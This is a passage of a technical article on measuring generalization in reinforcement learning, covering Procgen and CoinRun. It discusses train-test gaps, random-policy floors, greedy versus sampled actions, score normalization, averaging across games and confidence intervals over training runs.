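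The choice of action rule also changes the train-test gap. In miner, the gap was 1.55 with sampled actions and 0.61 with greedy ones. Using different rules for the two level sets would distort the gap much more. Subtracting miner's greedy held-out return of 0.60 from its sampled training return of 7.48 would give a gap of 6.88, mostly because of the change of rule.

### Why greedy play can fall below chance

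Keshari suggests that a greedy agent may repeat a failing course of action that random play would eventually abandon, because it always takes the top-ranked action, even when the network barely prefers it. This is plausible in Procgen because the games are deterministic. If a greedy agent without memory walks into a wall and sees the same image again, it will keep choosing the same action until the episode ends, whereas a sampling agent will eventually try something else.

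This explanation also fits the games where greedy play did better. In fruitbot, the screen keeps scrolling, so the robot can't get stuck in one place, and an occasional random move may steer it into a wall. In miner, heist and CoinRun, the agent can stand still or go back and forth. Keshari did not test this difference between the games.

Another possible cause is that several of the 15 actions often do the same thing. In miner, three actions move the robot left. Suppose the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.12 and gives 0.20 to moving down. The total probability of moving left is 0.36, but a greedy agent moves down because each leftward action is less likely on its own.

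To find these duplicates, Keshari copied game states reached by random play, applied every action to each copy, and compared the images and rewards over the next few steps. The games had between 4 and 11 distinct actions. A modified greedy rule then summed the probabilities of equivalent actions and picked from the group with the highest total. It chose a different group from the ordinary greedy rule on 38 percent of steps in miner, 61 percent in CoinRun and 73 percent in heist. Scores fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in miner, from 0.45 to 0.08 in heist, and from 3.57 to 2.71 in CoinRun. The new rule was not significantly better in any of the eight games, which suggests that split probabilities were not the main problem.

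This result weakens the explanation based on split probabilities, but it does not establish the one based on repeated failure. The grouping of actions may have been faulty. In starpilot, where the agents were most decisive, the modified rule lowered the mean return from 17.89 to 14.70. That drop was not significant over six runs, but it suggests that some actions with the same effect in random play have different effects in the situations a trained agent reaches. A more direct test would count how often greedy agents return to the same state and check whether an occasional random action helps them escape.

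Researchers can estimate how much the action rule is likely to matter from the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions:

$$H = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Entropy is 0 if one action has all the probability, and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ if all 15 are equally likely. Averaged over the states that the agents visited, it was 1.79 in starpilot, 2.09 in miner and 2.57 in heist. Greedy play fell significantly below the floor only in miner and heist, both above the cut-off of 2.0 that Keshari had set for an undecided policy.

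However, an agent can have high entropy and still have learned. Entropy was above the cut-off in six of the eight games, and in four of those six the sampled policy clearly beat the floor. Between 32 and 66 percent of the entropy in each game came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects, which makes no difference to how the agent plays. Comparing the return with the floor is a more direct test of whether the agent has learned.

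### A growing gap in heist

Keshari also trained agents on three of the games for 25 million steps. The heist results show why a train-test gap is hard to interpret without the random floor.

| Training steps | Levels | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Training | 3.54 | 4.42 | 1.16 |
| 8 million | Held-out | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| 25 million | Training | 3.54 | 6.94 | 3.55 |
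| 25 million | Held-out | 3.15 | 3.00 | 0.92 |

With sampled actions, the gap grew from 1.54 at 8 million steps to 3.94 after longer training because the agents became much better at the 200 levels they trained on. Their held-out return barely changed, from 2.88 to 3.00, and neither value was distinguishable from the random floor of 3.15. The larger gap is not evidence that longer training harmed generalization, because the agents had shown no ability on new levels at 8 million steps.

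The evaluation did not distinguish the sampled policy from random play at 25 million steps, but this does not prove that the two are equally good. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.73 to +0.44, so the agents might complete about four more levels in a hundred than a random player, though a large advantage is unlikely.

The greedy results at 8 million steps also give a positive gap of 0.71, but both returns are below the random floor, so the gap isn't a useful measure of how well a learned skill carries over. In Fruitbot, by contrast, the sampled gap grew from 1.22 to 5.92, but at 25 million steps the agents still scored 20.96 on held-out levels, against a floor of −2.66. These agents can play the game on new levels, though they play better on familiar ones.

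The shorter runs also used 16 copies of the game in parallel, while the longer ones used 256. With more copies, each update uses more data, so the 25-million-step agents had about 381 rounds of updates, against 1,953 for the shorter runs. The change in the gap therefore cannot be attributed to longer training alone. The experiment still shows that a training setup can raise the gap by several points without a measurable change in held-out return.

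Comparing the two network designs on heist leads to a similar problem. After 25 million steps, the sampled gap was 4.47 for IMPALA and 3.41 for FPN, a highly significant difference. FPN's smaller gap doesn't establish that it generalizes better, because neither design was shown to beat the random floor. Held-out returns were about 2.7 for IMPALA, just below the floor, and 3.3 for FPN, just above it. About a third of the difference in gap arose because IMPALA scored higher on the training levels. The rest came from FPN's higher held-out return, and the evidence for that advantage depended on which levels the program drew.

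### What Procgen researchers do in practice

Keshari read the released code of twelve projects published between 2019 and 2025 to find out how researchers usually evaluate Procgen agents. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-style agents. In nine of the eleven, the line that runs the evaluation doesn't specify an action rule. Three inherit sampling from a default setting, and six reuse the code that picks actions during training. Of the other two, one explicitly requests sampling, and the other, the Impoola code, has a documented option that samples for PPO and acts greedily for DQN.

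Six of the eleven projects, including the code released with Procgen, report held-out returns as running averages taken during training. None of them trains the agent on the held-out episodes, so these scores are still zero-shot. All six calculate the training return the same way, so the two numbers are comparable, but neither describes the final policy. Keshari did not measure how far such averages differ from the return of a fixed checkpoint, and does not claim that any published result is wrong.

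### Limits of the evidence

Keshari's study is a September 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, and no reply or replication seems to have appeared by early October. It covers one algorithm and half of the Procgen games, all in easy mode. Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing results from a first set of level draws, so the choice of tests was not fully independent of the data.

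The agents were also weak, averaging 0.19 on held-out levels after 8 million steps, on a scale where 0 is roughly the score of a policy that cannot see the game and 1 is roughly the maximum. Training omitted reward normalization, which is standard for Procgen, and this may have lowered their scores. In dodgeball, the sampled return of 1.09 was significantly above the random floor, but it does not indicate competent play because it was below the 1.5 that Procgen's creators list for a policy trained without the image.

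Stronger agents often put more probability on a single action, so the choice between sampled and greedy actions may matter less for them. But the heist result persisted at 25 million steps, where greedy agents scored 0.92 on held-out levels. Keshari also notes that the held-out curve for easy heist in the original Procgen paper ends near 2, which suggests that the lack of transfer in this game is not specific to one training setup.

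These limits mostly make it harder to predict how often the choice of action rule will reverse a conclusion in other work. They do less to weaken the case for measuring the random floor, which takes minutes and requires no training.

### What to state when reporting an evaluation

Researchers who publish a test return or a train-test gap should state:

- which checkpoint they evaluated and how they chose it, or that the score is a running average;
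- whether the agent sampled its actions or chose them greedily;
- the number of training runs, and the number of episodes per run;
- which levels belong to each set, and the seed used to draw from them;
- whether they used the same procedure on training and held-out levels;
- the random floor on both sets, measured with the same code and level draws;
- which statistical tests they used, and whether they chose them before seeing the results.

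## What the train-test gap shows and when it misleads

An accurately measured train-test gap can still rank two agents in the wrong order. The gap measures overfitting, meaning how much an agent's success depends on having practised the levels it plays. Overfitting is only one reason an agent scores badly on new levels.

### What the gap can show

An agent that has learned the game without memorizing particular levels should do equally well on training and test levels from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues therefore use the gap between the two to measure overfitting in CoinRun. Kirk and colleagues specify that a smaller gap means better generalization when training returns are equal.

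The CoinRun experiments trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply in which almost every episode had a new level. The researchers compared a small network with three convolutional layers to the deeper IMPALA network. They repeated each experiment five times with new training sets and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. A score is presumably the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the coin, since only the coin gives a reward and the highest scores are just below 100. The gaps below are differences between the published averages.

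| Training levels | Small: training | Small: test | Small: gap | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: test | IMPALA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
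| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 2.70 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

The 500-level row is close to the ideal case for using the train-test gap. Both networks almost mastered their training levels, but IMPALA scored 9.71 points higher on new ones. Only 1.31 of those points came from its higher training return, and the other 8.40 came from its smaller gap. The small network's main problem was therefore overfitting. Its test score of 70.54 alone could not have shown this, because an agent that reached the coin on 70 percent of both training and new levels would have the same test score but need a different remedy.

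The gap can also show when overfitting begins. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* followed PPO as it trained a simulated two-legged walker. Training and test performance rose together at first, then the agent began to overfit. The paper warns that researchers who select algorithms by training return will often pick the least robust one. Measuring both training and test returns regularly during training would reveal overfitting, although a widening gap doesn't necessarily mean that test return is falling.

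Theorists study the gap because they can relate it to differences between environments. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) names the difference between training and test reward as a metric of interest. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives an upper bound on its size from three quantities: how much the starting states differ, how much the transition dynamics differ, and how differently the network represents what it sees. Part of the proof tracks how far a training episode and a test episode can drift apart:

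$$\lVert s_t - s'_t \rVert \le \zeta + \nu\,\lVert s_{t-1} - s'_{t-1} \rVert.$$

Here $s_t$ and $s'_t$ are the states at step $t$ in the two environments, $\zeta$ limits the difference in dynamics, and $\nu$ limits how much a single step can magnify an existing difference. If the dynamics are identical, $\nu$ is 1.1 and the starting states are 0.01 apart, the bound after 50 steps is about 1.17. A small change can therefore produce a large gap in a long episode. However, the theorem limits only the distance between the two returns, so it also holds for a policy that plays badly in both environments.

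Kirk and colleagues also give a practical argument for measuring the gap. Benchmark tasks are often very unlike the tasks people eventually want an agent to perform, and reinforcement learning results vary greatly with the task and the tuning. If algorithm A has a higher test return than algorithm B but a much larger gap, a user might prefer B in a new setting, because its performance after deployment should stay closer to its training performance and it may be more robust.

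The train-test gap and the test return can rank two agents differently only when the agents' training returns differ, as A's and B's do. If the training returns are equal, the agent with the smaller gap must have the higher test return. Most of the gap's failures occur when training returns differ.

### Better agents with larger gaps

Choosing the agent with the smaller train-test gap can mean choosing the one that does worse on new levels. In CoinRun, the small network trained on 16,000 levels had a gap of 1.66, and IMPALA trained on 2,000 levels had a gap of 6.90. Yet IMPALA reached the coin on 90.92 percent of new levels and the small network on 87.58 percent. This difference of 3.34 points is large compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviations were 0.45 and 0.79.

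This comparison is between finished agents rather than networks, because one agent had eight times as many training levels. When both networks trained on the same number of levels, 500 or more, IMPALA always had the higher test return and the smaller gap, so comparing gaps identified the better network. But with large training sets, the gaps badly understated the difference in test return. At 16,000 levels, IMPALA's test return was 10.19 points higher, while its gap was only 1.39 points smaller. The other 8.80 points came from its higher training return.

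The worse design can also have the smaller gap when both designs train on the same levels. In Keshari's 8-million-step bigfish runs, the FPN agents averaged 6.70 on training levels and 4.42 on held-out levels, a gap of about 2.3. The IMPALA agents averaged 2.10 and 1.22, a gap of 0.88. FPN's gap was more than twice as large, but its held-out return was more than three times as high. IMPALA's held-out return was barely above the random floor of 0.84, so its agents had learned little that could fail to transfer.

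In five of Keshari's eight games, the design with the higher average held-out return also had the larger gap. Some of those differences are too small to be reliable with three runs per design, and in heist, one of the five, neither design clearly beat random play. In miner, however, the design with the smaller gap did better on held-out levels. The gap was more useful there because the two designs had similar training returns, 7.63 and 7.33.

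### Progress after the gap has closed

CoinRun-Platforms is a harder variant of CoinRun in which several coins lie on platforms across a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point and collecting all of them earns another 9, so scores are in points, not percentages. Cobbe and colleagues trained IMPALA agents with memory for 2 billion steps in this environment, with three runs for each training set size.

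| Training levels | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

With 25,600 training levels, the gap had practically disappeared. Unlimited levels then raised test return by another 30 percent, from 12.21 to 15.89, while the gap stayed near zero. Since test return equals training return minus the gap, any change in test return has two parts:

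$$\Delta\,\text{test return} = \Delta\,\text{training return} - \Delta\,\text{gap}.$$

Applying this to three stretches of the table gives the following split.

| Change in training levels | Change in test return | Part from training return | Part from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,600 | +6.69 | −3.68 | +10.37 |
| 1,600 to 25,600 | +3.30 | +1.87 | +1.43 |
| 25,600 to unlimited | +3.68 | +3.73 | −0.05 |

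At first, the agents' training return fell as the training sets grew, but the gap shrank by more, so test return rose. Between 1,600 and 25,600 levels, more than half of the improvement in test return came from higher training return, and beyond 25,600 levels, all of it did. A researcher who tracked only the gap would have seen no improvement beyond 25,600 levels, even though test return rose more there than it had between 1,600 and 25,600.

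Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rising training return to the implicit curriculum later seen in Procgen, in which agents generalize among their training levels. Better generalization of this kind raises both training and test returns, so it need not change the gap between them. The flat gap therefore doesn't show that overfitting had ended and the agents were simply learning the game better.

Even the score in the last row is well below the best achievable. The researchers found that training with unlimited levels converged only after about 6 billion steps, at a mean of about 20 points per level. The agents that stopped at 2 billion steps were therefore about 4 points below that mean, with a train-test gap of 0.07.

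Test performance can also improve without narrowing the gap, even before the gap has closed. In RandomMazes, the companion game in which an agent sees only part of a maze, going from 4,000 to 8,000 training levels raised the test score from 77.79 to 83.33. The gap barely changed, from 15.15 to 15.14, because the training score rose by almost the same amount.

### Small gaps without skill

A random policy has an expected gap of zero when the training and test levels are equally difficult. In Keshari's starpilot experiments, which used a shooting game, the random policy scored 1.40 on training levels and 1.67 on test levels, a gap of −0.27. The trained agents scored 18.12 and 18.35, a gap of −0.23, so the gap could not distinguish them from the random policy.

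Weak training has a similar effect. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* notes that some Procgen games have relatively small gaps only because agents do poorly on both training and test levels. In bossfight, for example, Keshari's IMPALA agents had a training return of 0.42 and a held-out return of 0.37, a gap of only 0.05. Procgen's creators list 0.5 as the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, so these agents had little skill to lose on new levels. The FPN agents had a larger gap in the same game, 0.62, but a much higher held-out return, 2.35.

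The gap also shrinks when an agent gets worse at its training levels. For the small CoinRun network, increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 16,000 reduced the gap by 31.00 points, but test return rose by only 20.79. The other 10.21 points, about a third of the reduction, came from a lower training return. Treating the whole reduction as improvement in test return would overstate that improvement by almost half.

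A smaller gap can be misleading, particularly with regularizers, the methods meant to prevent overfitting. Using 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues tested L2 regularization and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both noticeably reduced the gap, L2 more than dropout. The researchers plotted training and test scores together, so readers could see whether the gap shrank because test scores rose or because training scores fell. The gap alone would not show this. An extreme L2 penalty, for instance, would close the gap by pushing the network's weights towards zero until the policy no longer responded to the screen and the agent could not play.

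A difference in training return can account for the entire difference in gap between two agents. In Keshari's longer starpilot runs, the two network designs averaged 31.04 and 28.92 on training levels. The design with the lower training return had a significantly smaller gap (p = 0.010), but the two designs' held-out returns did not differ significantly (p = 0.90).

Kirk and colleagues see a use even for a method that shrinks the gap by lowering training return without raising test return. Combining it with a method that raises training return might raise test return, but only if the two do not interfere with each other, which researchers would have to test. Cobbe and colleagues found that L2 regularization, batch normalization and data augmentation together scored only slightly higher on test levels than the best of them alone, perhaps because they address similar causes. This result gives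 some reason for caution, although all three methods were aimed at generalization.

### Unequal levels and unequal rewards

Easier test levels may have hidden some overfitting in Keshari's CoinRun runs. The trained agents had a train-test gap of 0.02, which looks like perfect transfer, but the random policy had a gap of −0.34, meaning it scored better on the test levels than on the training levels.

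Keshari proposes subtracting the random policy's return on each set of levels from the trained agents' return before comparing the two sets. In CoinRun, the trained agents scored 2.80 points above the random policy on training levels and 2.44 above it on held-out levels, an adjusted gap of 0.36. But the random policy's train-test gap has a standard error of about 0.33, so the adjustment is too imprecise to establish that overfitting occurred. It is also approximate in principle, because levels that are easier for a random player are not necessarily easier for a skilled one.

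When the available reward differs between training and test levels, the train-test gap can hide a failure to generalize. Suppose training levels in a game like CoinRun-Platforms contain 5 coins and test levels contain 10, and the agent never earns the bonus for collecting them all. If it collects 80 percent of the coins in training and half of them in the test, it earns 4 points per training level and 5 per test level. Its gap is −1, although it is much worse at finding coins in the test. Kirk and colleagues point out that when rewards are not comparable between training and test, the size of the gap may be uninformative, and researchers can use it only to compare algorithms.

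Gaps from different games are not directly comparable either. In Keshari's runs of 25 million steps, the gap was 5.92 points in fruitbot and 3.94 in heist. The low and high reference scores that Procgen's creators list for easy mode are 33.9 points apart in fruitbot and 6.5 in heist. Dividing each gap by that range gives about 0.17 for fruitbot and 0.61 for heist, so fruitbot's gap is larger in points but smaller relative to its range.

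### Ratios and decibels

One way to remove the dependence on reward scale is to divide the two returns instead of subtracting them. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024), in *Metrics for Assessing Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Environments*, proposed a ratio and a version of it in decibels:

$$G_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{test return}}{\text{training return}}, \qquad G_{\text{dB}} = 10 \log_{10} G_{\text{ratio}}.$$

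An agent that earns the same return in training and testing has a test-to-train ratio of 1, or 0 decibels. Halving the return gives about −3 decibels, and cutting it to a tenth gives −10. The ratio is convenient for stating requirements, such as keeping at least 95 percent of the training return, while the decibel scale makes very large drops stand out.

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the gap by 10 but leaves the ratio unchanged. Adding a constant to every return changes the ratio but not the gap. Ratios therefore make sense only when returns are positive and have a meaningful zero. In fruitbot, where a random player averages less than zero, the ratio has no sensible interpretation. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska also had numerical problems with decibels when returns were close to zero.

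The ratio sometimes corrects the gap's ranking. In bigfish, it is 0.66 for FPN and 0.58 for IMPALA, which favours the better agents. But in CoinRun, it is 0.98 for the small network trained on 16,000 levels and 0.93 for IMPALA trained on 2,000, so the small network still ranks higher despite playing worse. An agent that fails equally often on training and test levels has a perfect ratio. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that relative measures hide the original performance and that failure is easier to generalize than success.

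They tested the measures on simulated control tasks, training each agent at one value of a physical property and testing it at 20 values between 10 and 200 percent of the original. One algorithm's return on walking tasks rose as they increased the gearing of the walker's hips. They say such a rise could mean that the change made the task easier or that the agent had trained poorly, and they suspect poor training here.

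Their table of average results contains large negative gaps, but these probably come from how the averages were calculated. A mean difference $D$ and a mean ratio $r$ for the same agents imply a training return of $D/(1-r)$. All 30 combinations of algorithm and task in the table fit a single training return of about 695. Three algorithms are very unlikely to earn the same training return on ten different tasks, so the calculation seems to have used a common reference instead of each agent's own score. On a pole-balancing task, one agent has an average gap of −305.54 with a standard deviation of 0.00. It evidently scored the same in every environment, including its training environment, so its true gap was zero.

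### When to prefer the smaller gap

Kirk and colleagues recommend judging algorithms first by their overall performance on benchmarks that pose a specific problem, such as visual distractions or sparse rewards. They would keep the train-test gap as a secondary measure, which could break ties between algorithms with very similar test returns and inform users who need strong assurances about test performance more than they need the highest expected return.

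When two agents have the same test return, breaking the tie in favor of the smaller gap means choosing the agent with the lower training return. In Keshari's longer starpilot runs, this rule would select the design that scored about 2 points less on training levels and no better on new ones. That choice makes sense only if the higher training return came from memorization that would do harm elsewhere. If agents will sometimes meet their training levels again after deployment, the one with the larger gap has an advantage.

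The case for choosing algorithm B despite its lower test return depends on how gaps change in a new setting. Let A be the IMPALA agent trained on 2,000 CoinRun levels and B the small network trained on 16,000. If training returns stay the same and both gaps grow by a factor $k$, the test returns become

$$97.82 - 6.90k \quad \text{and} \quad 89.24 - 1.66k.$$

They are equal at $k \approx 1.64$. B would therefore do better if the new setting enlarged both gaps by more than about 64 percent, which a substantial shift could plausibly do. But if both agents lost the same number of points in the new setting, A would stay ahead however large the loss.

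Cobbe and colleagues' results do not suggest that an algorithm's gap stays the same across tasks. With 16,000 training levels, IMPALA had a gap of 0.27 and a test score of 97.77 in CoinRun, but a gap of 11.70 and a test score of 87.49 in RandomMazes, where the network also had memory. Since neither measure stayed constant, researchers choosing between them would need to rank many algorithms by each measure on one group of tasks and check which ranking better predicted test returns on another group. Kirk and colleagues argue for the smaller gap by reasoning, without such an experiment.

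The gap compares two averages, so it hides how an agent's failures are spread over the levels. A user worried about bad outcomes would learn more from how returns vary across the test levels. The gap is more helpful to someone who has to train an agent in a new setting and cannot set aside any levels for testing, because estimating the usual shortfall is better than assuming the agent will do as well on new levels as it did in training.

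Some researchers still put the gap first. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which trains agents to probe computer networks for security weaknesses, lists the gap as the first of two ways to evaluate generalization and repeats the argument that a smaller gap means less deviation after deployment. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) bases its first finding about language models on a related measure, which compares a model trained on the training split with an oracle trained on the test split.

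Two papers rely on test performance instead. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) compares network designs by their normalized scores on test levels. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the gap to show that ordinary PPO overfits, then cites its own method's test return as evidence of improvement. Keshari calls the gap the field's "headline transfer metric" but observes that most works report held-out return on its own.

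## Reporting absolute returns: scales, averages and uncertainty

Test return is the zero-shot objective, so reporting it shows how well the agent did at the intended task. It is also harder to improve artificially than the train-test gap, because an agent can shrink the gap by playing worse on its training levels but can raise its test return only by playing new levels better. Users can also compare test return with a requirement. If a delivery robot has to reach its destination on 95 percent of new routes, a test success rate of 91 percent shows that it falls short, but a train-test gap of 2 percentage points does not show whether it meets the requirement.

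A raw test return is still hard to interpret. After 8 million training steps, Keshari's agents averaged 18.35 on held-out levels in starpilot and 5.72 in CoinRun, but a reader can't tell from these averages alone which game the agents played better. The reader also needs to know which scores are bad and good in each game, and how much the averages would change if someone repeated the experiment.

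### A common scale for different games

Normalization rescales each game's return so that a fixed low reference becomes 0 and a fixed high reference becomes 1:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

For the low reference, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* uses the score of a policy trained with the image hidden. The high reference depends on the game. In 11 of the 16 games, including CoinRun, miner and heist, it is the maximum score, which is trivial to compute. For caveflyer, chaser and climber, the researchers generated many levels and averaged the highest reward available on each. For starpilot and fruitbot, a theoretical bound is easy to state, but the score an agent can reach in practice is not obvious, so they trained PPO for 8 billion steps with batches eight times the usual size and used its final score. They watched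 the resulting policies and judged them very close to optimal. An agent that outscored those policies would have a normalized return above 1.

The table applies the easy-mode constants to Keshari's held-out returns, from agents that sampled their actions.

| Game | Test return | $R_{\min}$ | $R_{\max}$ | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 18.35 | 2.5 | 64 | 0.26 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | −1.5 | 32.4 | 0.72 |
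| Bigfish | 2.82 | 1 | 40 | 0.05 |
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 5 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Miner | 5.93 | 1.5 | 13 | 0.39 |
| Dodgeball | 1.09 | 1.5 | 19 | −0.02 |
| Bossfight | 1.36 | 0.5 | 13 | 0.07 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 3.5 | 10 | −0.10 |

Without normalization, the two games with the largest scores would dominate any average. The eight raw returns have a mean of 7.63, and starpilot and fruitbot account for about two thirds of it. If the heist agents doubled their return to 5.76, the raw mean would rise by as much as if the starpilot agents improved from 18.35 to 21.23. That gain is 44 percent of the distance between the two references for heist, but less than 5 percent for starpilot.

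Heist and dodgeball have negative scores because their agents earned less than the blind policy. A negative score does not mean that the agent lost points or played worse than chance. The dodgeball agents, for example, beat the random floor. Researchers should leave negative scores in the average, since replacing them with zero would hide the difference between a weak agent and one that does worse than the blind policy.

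Easy and hard mode have different normalization constants, so using the wrong set can greatly change a score. Starpilot's return of 18.35 normalizes to 0.26 with the easy constants but would be 0.50 with the hard ones.

### Averaging over games

The eight normalized scores have a mean of 0.19 and a median of 0.11, which is halfway between the scores of the two middle games, bossfight and CoinRun. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The remaining four games, bigfish, bossfight, CoinRun and starpilot, average 0.13.

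Fruitbot accounts for most of the difference. Its score of 0.72 is almost half of the total, and the mean of the other seven games is 0.11. Procgen's creators recommend the mean because they think it gives a better signal than the median, and because they designed the games to be similarly difficult so that no small group would dominate. One game does dominate here, because these agents learned Fruitbot fairly well and most of the others hardly at all.

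The choice of average can change which agent looks better. The results below are from the same calculation for each of Keshari's two network designs.

| Network design | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 0.173 | 0.123 | 0.126 |
| FPN | 0.203 | 0.118 | 0.133 |

FPN leads on the mean and very slightly on the interquartile mean, while IMPALA leads on the median. With three runs per design in each game, none of these differences is convincing, but a researcher who chose the average after seeing the results could report either design as the winner. The median depends on only the middle two of the eight games, so even a large improvement in one of the other six may leave it unchanged. The interquartile mean uses the middle four, which makes it a poor summary for someone who cares about the best or worst games. It would not change if the fruitbot agents became perfect,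 for example.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend taking the interquartile mean of the scores from all runs in all games together. With eight games and five runs each, that means sorting 40 scores, dropping the 10 lowest and 10 highest, and averaging the remaining 20. An unstable game can then have some of its runs counted in the average and others dropped. Trumpp and colleagues summarize their Procgen results this way, with five runs in each of 16 games.

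When there is a required score, averaging the shortfalls may be more informative than averaging the scores. If the required normalized return is $\gamma$ and the scores are $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average shortfall is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\ \gamma - x_i).$$

Agarwal and colleagues call this the optimality gap, which is unrelated to the train-test gap. If the target score were 0.25 in every game, the eight games above would have an average shortfall of 0.14. Their mean of 0.19 is only 0.06 below the target, because the surplus in fruitbot offsets failures in five other games.

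### Choosing the references

Every normalized score depends on which returns the researcher counts as 0 and 1. For the same agents, using the random floor instead of the blind policy as 0 would raise the mean score across the eight games from 0.19 to 0.24, and CoinRun's score from 0.14 to 0.36.

A uniformly random policy is the easiest reference to measure, but it is also easy to beat. Keshari suggests the best constant action as a stricter alternative. To find it, a researcher runs 15 policies that each repeat a single action and keeps the one with the highest return, ideally choosing it on validation levels. In a game where the goal always lies to the right, holding the right button might do better than random play. The blind policy, which acts without seeing the screen, is in principle stricter still because it can learn any mixture of actions that works without looking, but it has to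 be trained. Comparing an agent with the random policy tests whether it does better than chance, while comparing it with the blind policy tests whether seeing the screen helped it.

The top of the scale can be set at the theoretical maximum, which does not depend on anyone's training run. But the agent may be unable to reach it if it sees only part of the level or if some levels have no solution. Atari researchers instead set the top at a human player's score, which counts as 1. This makes results easy to explain, but the scale then depends on who played and how much they practised, and a score of 1 may not be close to the best possible.

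When the maximum return is unknown, an oracle agent trained on the test levels or on the full distribution of levels provides a high reference score. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), agents faced a huge space of tasks whose rewards had very different scales. The researchers built up a set of agents capable of each goal and divided scores by the return of the best mixture of those agents. They reported percentiles of each agent's normalized scores, up to the median, instead of an average because they wanted agents that fail badly on as few tasks as possible.

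### The shortfall from an oracle

An agent's shortfall from an oracle is the difference between their returns on the same test levels:

$$\text{shortfall} = R(\pi_{\text{oracle}}, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

This compares two agents on one set of levels, whereas the train-test gap compares one agent on two sets. Adding and subtracting the agent's training return shows how the two are related:

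$$\text{shortfall} = \big[R(\pi_{\text{oracle}}, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}})\big] + \text{GenGap}(\pi).$$

The train-test gap equals the shortfall from the oracle only if the oracle earns as much on the test levels as the agent earns in training. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 25,600 levels had almost no gap, but their shortfall was 3.68 points with the agents trained on unlimited levels as the oracle.

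*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) uses a similar comparison during training to estimate an agent's regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent earned. The method estimates it by training a second agent on the same levels and subtracting the first agent's return from the second's. If the second agent plays poorly, the estimate will be too low, and the first agent will seem to have little left to learn.

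The same caution applies to oracles. An oracle trained on a few hundred test levels may memorize them and set a standard that no agent could meet on new levels. An oracle trained on the full distribution is a fairer comparison, especially if it uses the same algorithm and number of steps. An oracle is also not necessarily an upper limit, since Bono and colleagues found that agents trained in noise-free games often beat agents trained under the test conditions.

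### Training runs and sampled levels

Two runs of the same program can produce agents of very different quality, because the agents start with different network weights and collect different experience. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an agent from the algorithm that produces it. A claim about an algorithm needs several runs, even if the researcher tests each agent thoroughly.

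Suppose five runs have success rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each measured over 1,000 episodes. Treating the 5,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of about 0.006 for the mean of 0.7. This is far too small, because all 1,000 episodes in a run come from the same network. Treating each run as a single observation gives a standard error of 0.071.

For $n$ runs with mean $\bar{M}$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is

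$$\bar{M} \pm t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The multiplier $t$ is larger when there are fewer runs, because few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. It is 4.303 for three runs, 2.776 for five and 2.262 for ten. In the example with five runs, the interval extends from about 0.50 to 0.90. In bigfish, Keshari's three FPN runs averaged 4.42 with a standard error of 0.49, which gives an interval from about 2.3 to 6.5. The formula assumes that run scores are roughly normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check this.

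The test levels are also a sample. If $n$ runs each play one episode on each of the same $m$ levels, the variance of their mean return is

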